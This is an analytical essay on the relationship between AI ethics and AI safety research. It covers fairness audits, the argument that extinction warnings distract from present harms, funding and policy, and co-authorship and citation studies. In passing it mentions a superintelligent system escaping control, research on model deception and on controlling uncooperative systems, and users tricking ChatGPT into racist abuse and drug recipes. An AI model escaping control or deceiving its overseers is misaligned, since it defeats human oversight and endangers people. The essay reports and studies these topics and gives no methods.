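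Researchers can't determine mathematically which definition the bank should use. If fewer women can repay loans because employers underpay them, applying equality of opportunity doesn't correct that injustice. Kusner and Loftus suggest modelling the causes of such differences, so that researchers can ask whether a person would have received a different decision if, say, their religion had been different. They also want people likely to be affected by an algorithm to help develop it.

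Researchers who favour legal accountability care more about who is held responsible when the software fails than about perfecting it. Robert Williams sued Detroit over his arrest, and under the 2024 settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition match. The settlement didn't make the software more accurate, but its mistakes should now do less damage. But people can sue only once they find out that an algorithm harmed them, and the patients who missed out on extra care had no way of knowing.

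Others think some systems should not exist at all. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that companies should close the gaps in their error rates, but a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for identifying people at a protest. The work of closing the gaps can also do harm. To make its face software fairer, IBM assembled a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to this use. San Francisco and several other American cities restricted or banned face recognition instead, and IBM left the market in 2020.

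Kusner and Loftus work on technical fairness but accept part of this argument. They say a more accurate model for predicting crime would not solve many of the ethical problems with policing and could hide the need for deeper change. A researcher can reasonably want to repair the hospital software but abolish predictive policing, because extra suspicion rarely benefits people the way extra care benefits the sick.

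### Can engineers use the advice?

Roytburg and Miller describe a common criticism of AI ethics, which they call the scoping argument. On this view, engineers told to make a model just or inclusive may have no idea what to change in its design or training. Someone improving a chatbot on a deadline would find it easier to test whether it leaks passwords than whether it respects marginalised communities.

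The two founding audits answer the broad form of this criticism well. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the problem to a specific mistake, the use of cost to represent illness, and helped the manufacturer correct it. After *Gender Shades*, three companies improved their products within seven months. The law also provides some workable standards. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a company hires 25% of the women who apply, it should hire at least 20% of the men.

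Some recommendations were also meant for people other than engineers. "Don't sell this to the police" is a clear instruction to a chief executive, though it doesn't cover how to train a model. AI safety has a similar problem, since nobody can write a complete specification of human values for a model to follow.

The criticism is stronger for general-purpose models. The hospital software did one task, so auditors could compare its scores with patients' health. A chatbot might write job references and give medical advice, and fairness means something different in each. Ethics researchers can test particular uses, but they have no single error rate to reduce.

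### What they want for the pace of AI

Many ethics-focused researchers oppose the race to build larger models, though they do not fear superintelligence. Gebru's call for slow AI is the best-known example. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute so that researchers could work outside the large technology companies. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper had already urged developers to weigh the environmental and social costs before building a larger model. The reasons for going slower are mostly practical, since people need time to document data, consult those affected and decide whether a product is worth having.

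But researchers concerned with bias needn't want to slow AI down. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote an influential 2017 study showing that software picks up human prejudices from ordinary text, and he calls for neither a pause nor acceleration. Obermeyer and colleagues helped a company improve a product it would keep selling. If better software sends extra nurses to the sickest patients, a fairness researcher has good reason to want hospitals to adopt it quickly.

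Even researchers who want AI to slow down may have different systems in mind. For example, Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would limit computation, but it would not have stopped the hospital software or the three face products, which all used far too little computation to reach the limits.

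## Do warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Many ethics-focused researchers say that warnings of extinction divert attention and money from people whom AI already harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the distraction argument and set it out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

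- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves
- it helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also observe that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates in their industries and usually played down the risks. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral.

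The argument is easier to test if we split it into three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. The second is that AI safety attracts money and talent that would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. The third is that lawmakers and companies guard against catastrophes instead of discrimination.

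All three claims compare the world with one in which fewer people warned of extinction, so the growth of AI safety is not enough to prove them. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the result depends on whether the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and resources. Suppose donors give $60 million a year to AI ethics and $40 million to AI safety, and the warnings then double the safety budget to $80 million. If the total stays at $100 million, ethics falls to $20 million. But if the warnings also attract new donors and the total rises to $150 million, ethics gets $70 million, which is more than before even though its share has dropped from 60% to 47%. Safety overtakes ethics in both cases, so an ethics researcher could easily mistake the second for the first.

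### Public concern

The best evidence on how the public responds to these warnings comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

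Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

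This table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
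| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. In February they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of extinction distracted from present harms. Participants in June considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

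Only one result favours the distraction argument. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

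These experiments measured people's reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a foundation with a limited budget or a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in funding or regulation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing them to show that the whole claim is false.

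Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to take much of it away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these messages have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups that want more public pressure on AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. The claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms looks wrong, at least in the short term.

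### Money and researchers

AI safety now has a lot of money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The digest's figures for all funders add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice.

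The available figures for AI ethics funding are less complete, but the known sums are smaller. Humanity AI, a fund run by ten American foundations, announced just over $18 million in grants in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, $8 million went to the first 12 organisations, including $500,000 for the institute that Gebru founded. The foundations have committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to Griffin (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a post on a commercial blog. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that 18 funders pledged €10 million for similar work in Europe.

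The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it because they leave out most of what universities, governments and companies spend on fairness research. Some "safety" money also pays for work on present harms. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, includes the effects of AI on young people. On the other side of the comparison, Humanity AI pays for journalism and education as well as research.

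But a gap in funding doesn't show that one field took the other's money. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. If its donors stopped worrying about AI, they might well give more to the other causes rather than pay for audits of lending software. The Ford Foundation works on inequality and had reasons to fund AI ethics before the extinction statement. Philanthropists had already committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI by 2023, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. Humanity AI began in October 2025, the same month as the call to prohibit superintelligence.

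Erich Grunewald looked for signs that the open letters of spring 2023 had drawn attention away from AI ethics. As Häggström summarises the study, AI ethics seems to have gained attention and resources over the rest of that year. But GPT-4 came out at about the same time as the first letter and made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so ethics might have grown even faster without the warnings.

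Displacement is more plausible for researchers than for donors, because a student who chooses one doctoral project can't do another. By Silva's count, safety papers overtook ethics papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, but the total number of papers almost tripled, so a field could lose share and still grow. The claim about money and talent is possible but so far unproven. Finding out whether safety attracted people who would otherwise have studied bias would require following their careers or asking them.

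### Laws and public bodies

Politicians have often worked on both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. California and New York have since adopted laws on catastrophic risk. Silva sees these laws as part of a shift away from harms to the public, but adopting a law on catastrophic risk doesn't repeal existing laws on discrimination. To show distraction, critics would need to identify a bill on present harms that failed because legislators were working on extinction risk instead.

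A better example is Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

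It is less clear that fear of extinction caused the change. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee and listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The last two are present harms. He also presented the change as a way to help the economy grow. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security, and warned that military uses of AI carry risks of their own.

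Still, a government statement to Parliament that month cited the *International AI Safety Report* on risks that come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Warnings about uncontrollable AI therefore helped to justify the institute's new role. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so bias may never have been a large part of its work. National security concerns explain the decision at least as well as concerns about extinction do.

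### Company safety frameworks

The distraction argument is strongest on company policy. Most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but not for discrimination, so a model could spread stereotypes to millions of users without triggering any response. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro found that the frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

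They name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm that people cause unintentionally through ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples weaken the excuse that discrimination is too vague to set a threshold for. A company could also adopt the 80% rule that American employment regulators use, and review any hiring product that fails it.

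A company may deal with bias outside its safety framework. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But Google acted after a public embarrassment, whereas a framework is supposed to commit a company to acting before release.

The omission is therefore real, and fear of catastrophe clearly influenced what the frameworks contain. It is harder to say whether that fear displaced anything. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and might not have written one without the worry about catastrophes. Silva and Oduro are more persuasive about later effects. They argue that frameworks determine which tests companies build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published. If so, a narrow definition of safety could gradually draw effort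 away from addressing discrimination, even if nobody intended it to.

### Should the two fields join forces?

*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the conflict over a fixed pool of attention and funding rests mostly on misunderstandings. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. The essay's 2024 draft describes the effect of one field on the other as an open empirical question that only preliminary studies have addressed. Those studies give reason to doubt that the pool is fixed, but they can't rule out competition for a particular grant or a minister's time.

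The draft is more convincing about who accuses whom. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that the demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Selective quotation can make the dispute worse than it needs to be. Hinton said that AI replacing us as the most intelligent beings is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres left out the second part, as did Silva and Oduro, which makes Hinton seem to dismiss harms he had only called less serious. Häggström calls Gebru and Torres's omission malicious.

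Silva and Oduro also quote a less conciliatory remark by Tegmark. He was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He is right that surveillance would not matter after extinction, but that is no reason to neglect it while people are alive.

The two sides disagree about how serious the risk of extinction is, and evidence about budgets can't settle that. Attention to extinction is a distraction only if it displaces something more important. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent AI ethicist, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, all money spent on it is wasted, even if none of it came from AI ethics. If Hinton is right that the risk is real, moving some money from bias to extinction could be justified.

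Häggström thinks the two fields can cooperate without settling this question, because both, unlike accelerationists, want developers to proceed carefully. He borrows an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote after ChatGPT's release, when users were tricking it into producing racist abuse and drug recipes, that companies didn't know how to control their models. People worried about racist AI and people worried about AI killing them both need developers to solve that problem. Häggström also advises safety researchers to talk less about distant generations and more about the danger to people alive now.

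Such an alliance would work well for legal liability or independent audits, which both fields already support, but less well for a licensing system that left powerful AI to a handful of companies. Some safety researchers would welcome having fewer developers to watch, while many ethics researchers consider concentrated power one of the main harms. Häggström, who says his "true heart" is in AI safety, also speculates that ideology and a habit of mocking science fiction keep ethicists from taking extinction seriously. He admits that this is the most speculative part of the essay, and it is unlikely to win over many ethicists.

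### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could grow into an existential risk, whereas everyone discussed so far treats the two as separate. In what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, a superintelligent system escapes control and destroys humanity or ruins its prospects in one abrupt event.

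The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems cause limited damage in different places, such as false news, stolen data or lost jobs.
2. The damage spreads, because economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another.
3. The problems reinforce one another. A government that increases surveillance provokes resistance, for example, and responds with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes so fragile that one more shock pushes it past the point of recovery.

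Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people no longer trust governments that watch them constantly. A cyber-attack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and disinformation keeps people from cooperating. Countries that can't manage their own emergencies start wars.

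Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made the more modest claim that present AI can make other existential dangers worse. In an invented example, a huge attack on power grids has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse when people trust emergency broadcasts, but a 3% chance when fake broadcasts are everywhere. Getting rid of the fakes would cut the risk of collapse from such an attack by two-thirds, even if it didn't prevent any attacks.

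One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the world recovered from COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent.

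Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it is realistic, and proposes that regulators in different sectors watch for early warnings and share what they find, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI. This arrangement would be useful even if the risk of collapse were small. However, Kasirzadeh leaves the danger thresholds and probabilities for an accumulative catastrophe to later research.

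Even if it is only a possibility, Kasirzadeh's scenario weakens the idea that researchers must choose between present harms and extinction, because work against disinformation or mass surveillance might also reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every present harm is existential. The scenario depends mostly on cyber-attacks, mass unemployment and distrust. A hospital could assign extra nurses to the wrong patients for decades without causing civilisation to collapse.

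On the accumulative view, the missing thresholds in company frameworks could be a safety problem as well as an ethical one. If a widely used model repeatedly shut the same group out of jobs and housing, its members would have good reason to stop trusting the institutions that used it, and a country needs that trust in an emergency. A safety researcher who accepts this has a reason to want other companies to copy NVIDIA's rule. An ethics researcher already wanted the rule, and might resent having to link discrimination to extinction before anyone would write one.

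## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics as research fields?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own field, and few of their papers discuss the other field's arguments. The size of this gap, and especially the claim that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field, depends on what counts as safety research and on how we count the many people who work on both.

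### How AI safety became a field

AI ethics has had two main conferences of its own since 2018, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. Its researchers often share new work as preprints and blog posts.

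Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace this culture to three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They describe four ways in which these ideas developed and spread:

- online community-building, through careers advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
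- prize competitions

AI safety has grown through papers, but also through forums, careers advice and prize competitions, which are not typical ways for an academic field to grow. A student could use all three without ever meeting a professor who worked on AI safety. Silva and Oduro summarise an earlier paper in which Ahmed and colleagues describe safety researchers as a lively but insular community with its own vocabulary, a shared concern about catastrophic risk and overlapping sources of funding. Researchers have less need to persuade outsiders when they can get funding from people who already share their concerns.

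However, Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is more insular than AI ethics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that independence also let safety researchers avoid some of academia's drawbacks, though they may have lost some of its strengths. For example, researchers can publish a forum post the day they finish it, but nobody has to review it first.

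Universities now seem to be at the centre of the field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, maps the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less with outsiders than universities did. Fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations, but they made up over 60% of the 25% of authors who did the most to connect others. The students call the field a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence.

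Readers of the post thought 200 papers were too few, and one pointed out that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students also chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists that safety researchers recommend. Their network therefore shows the field's accepted core, and any links to AI ethics are more likely to be at the field's edges.

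### Who writes papers with whom?

To look for those links, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

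Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or, if it matched both sets, mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together. They then linked coauthors, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev and Ella work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with one another, Dev has written with Ella, and Chloe has written with Dev. Four of the five links are within a field, so homophily is 80%. For safety alone it is 75%, because three of the four links involving a safety researcher are within safety. For ethics alone it is 50%. The overall figure is higher than either because the link between Chloe and Dev is included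 in both fields' figures but counted only once in the total.

Roytburg and Miller found an overall homophily of 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They say the overall figure shows that over four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, we would expect around 50%, so the two fields look strongly separated.

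That description is hard to reconcile with their own labels, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. This matters because homophily depends on how mixed authors are counted. Suppose Chloe is mixed. If mixed authors form a third group, only two of the five links join members of the same group, and homophily falls to 40%. If we leave Chloe out, the only links left are Ana with Ben and Dev with Ella, and homophily rises to 100%. If we count her as a safety author again, it returns to 80%.

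Roytburg and Miller don't explain which of these they did. They probably didn't use a third group, because their three percentages are exactly consistent with every link joining two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. They also can't have left out the mixed authors, if the labels work as they describe. A paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so someone with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords. Without mixed authors, there would be no links between the fields and homophily would be 100%. Most likely, they put each mixed author in the field that matched more of that author's keywords.

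The 83.1% would then measure which field each person works in more. A collaboration between two researchers who each divide their work 60/40 between safety and ethics would count as within safety. The method also creates some of the similarity itself, because two people who write all their papers together automatically get the same label. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the other author.

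But someone who counts as mixed hasn't necessarily crossed between the fields. The safety list includes "explainability" and "human feedback", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "misinformation". A person who wrote nine papers on tricking chatbots and mentioned hate speech in one of them would count as mixed.

The other well-known result is that about 5% of papers account for over 85% of the links between the fields, although the detailed results are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their field, so the result is weak evidence about the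 divide itself.

Their measure of distance is more useful. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. This is good evidence of a gap, though a modest one. Within the same five steps, they could connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

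### Do the fields ignore each other's arguments?

To find out how often researchers read and discuss work by people they never write with, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers were all those published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

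A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both. With scores of 1 and 2 counted as low, this produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
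| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the substance of the dispute, but low scores can't show that anyone refused, because most researchers write about one problem at a time. A paper about making an image classifier work in fog would score low because AI ethics has little to do with its subject. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with this sort of robustness or with resisting attacks.

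To find refusal, someone would have to look for papers that omit clearly relevant work from the other field. Good candidates would include a proposal for a new toxicity filter that ignored the evidence of harm to speakers of African American English, or an ethics paper that dismissed loss of control without discussing any tests of current models. Without a count of such papers, ordinary specialisation is the better explanation for most of the 95.4%.

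Still, about 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, and most references are brief. This is harder to excuse when the two fields work on the same problems, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study misleading benchmarks, opaque models, weak governance and how to teach a system human values. Researchers who don't read the other field's work may duplicate it.

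Open conflict is much rarer in papers than the public dispute would suggest. Only 32 papers were classified as radical confrontation, 26 of them from ethics. This fits Häggström's impression that most of the attacks come from the ethics side, but those 26 are only 1.5% of ethics papers. Some argue, for example, that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that the systems in use often lack. The study did not cover social media or forums, where researchers may well be ruder.

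The 59 papers that bridge the fields are mostly about values and governance. About 30% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers, and none deal with technical robustness. A bridging paper might be about whose preferences to use in a safety method that trains a model on human preferences.

These small numbers depend heavily on the model's scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62 but means these higher figures are not an independent check. They also left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which applies social science to safety and is an obvious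 place to look for overlap.

### What counts as a safety paper?

Silva and Oduro's much larger study covers 69,290 conference papers. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

The two fields overlap mainly at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, which published about 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers. The three specialist ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers in six years.

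Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety research only if it is about keeping highly capable systems aligned, secure and under control. Few such systems existed in 2020, so this definition probably makes the growth look steeper than a broader one would. Roytburg and Miller also include work on making any model reliable or explainable, and they found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers over the whole period.

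The two studies differ greatly on which papers count as safety research. Excluding papers on explainability, 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety appeared in both collections. Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% in a separate category for reliability and explanation, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. A researcher who makes medical software more reliable could therefore be a safety researcher in one study and belong to neither field in the other. The studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

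An even broader definition would remove the boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple idea that safety research is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. *Gender Shades* and the audit of the hospital software would then both be safety research, and AI ethics would largely be a branch of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field.

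Definitions matter most for Silva and Oduro's findings on race. Only 8 of their 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. But their rules normally classify a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics, so most papers about racist chatbots could not count as safety. They acknowledge that the result is "partly true by construction". They defend the rule by saying that it copies the definition in company safety frameworks, whose effects they want to study.

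They also offer three checks that they say don't depend on the labels. One of these, how rarely safety papers mention race, does depend on them, because the rules determine which papers count as safety. The other two are better. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the racial harm in the language of safety, and 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. So research on racial harm seems to be separate from AI safety, although we can't tell from the study how much of that separation its own rules created.

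### Attempts to bring the fields together

The most prominent attempt to bring the two fields together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, the idea followed the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. ICT4Peace reported that it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its second conference, a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*, an enthusiastic account of the event.

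The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has some support from the ethics side, as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate. But some of its money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), lists a recommended $1.95 million for general support. An ethics researcher who objected to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter might reasonably wonder how equal the two sides are within the association.

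Some participants had similar doubts. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, most of them recruited through the 2026 conference. Interviewees liked the idea of a shared venue but felt that it still favoured safety. One said "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the efforts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year".

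Bo and colleagues' interviews suggest that differences in methods and funding separate researchers, as well as differences in belief. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, a funding problem that joint conferences would not solve even if they introduced researchers to each other. Technical researchers, who collaborated least with other disciplines, also tended to value research with human participants less than social researchers did.

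Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in the association's proceedings, complain that even the association's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist harmful requests and also treat different groups fairly. Shared tests would reveal trade-offs that separate tests can miss.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would encourage the fields to share research problems without trying to merge their communities or philosophies, because separate groups may notice different things. This more limited aim seems more realistic, since people can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone.

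### What a researcher's field reveals about their stance

A researcher's field is a fairly good guide to the harms they study, the methods they use and the people they write with, but much weaker evidence of what they expect from AI or how fast they want companies to build it. None of the three large studies of papers surveyed authors about either.

Most published safety research isn't directly about catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling uncooperative systems, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The true share is probably higher, because safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences. Companies also need models that follow instructions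 and resist attacks in order to sell them, so an accelerationist could willingly write most of the safety papers they counted.

Researchers don't always choose their topics freely. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark results and achieving AGI. The student planned to include the social questions they thought important while "making it still look like an AI research PhD". A woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". These researchers' publications are therefore probably a poor guide to their priorities.

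In the survey, 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one area. Participants also rated four possible risks, and on average judged both biased decisions and human extinction to be among the more serious. Technical, social and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious the risks were. This agreement may not extend to the wider fields, because people who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI are more likely than most to care about both. The survey also grouped people by discipline rather than by whether they worked on safety or ethics, so a mathematician who works on fairness would count as technical.

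A better test would match researchers' publications with their answers to questions about extinction, discrimination and the pace of development. If the answers of safety and ethics researchers overlapped heavily, the labels on their papers would mostly describe what they work on and would be a poor guide to their stance.

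## What do surveys say AI researchers believe?

Researchers' publications reveal little about their stance, so surveys are an obvious alternative, and thousands of researchers have answered surveys about AI since 2016. Depending on the question, roughly 40% to 50% give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad, but only a few percent name extinction as their greatest worry. They disagree about whether AI should develop faster or slower, but about 70% want society to prioritize safety research more.

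### Three percent or half?

In June 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) began emailing people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 of the replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table gives the four most common worries and some others relevant to the three positions.

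| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress slowing or pausing | 1.0% |

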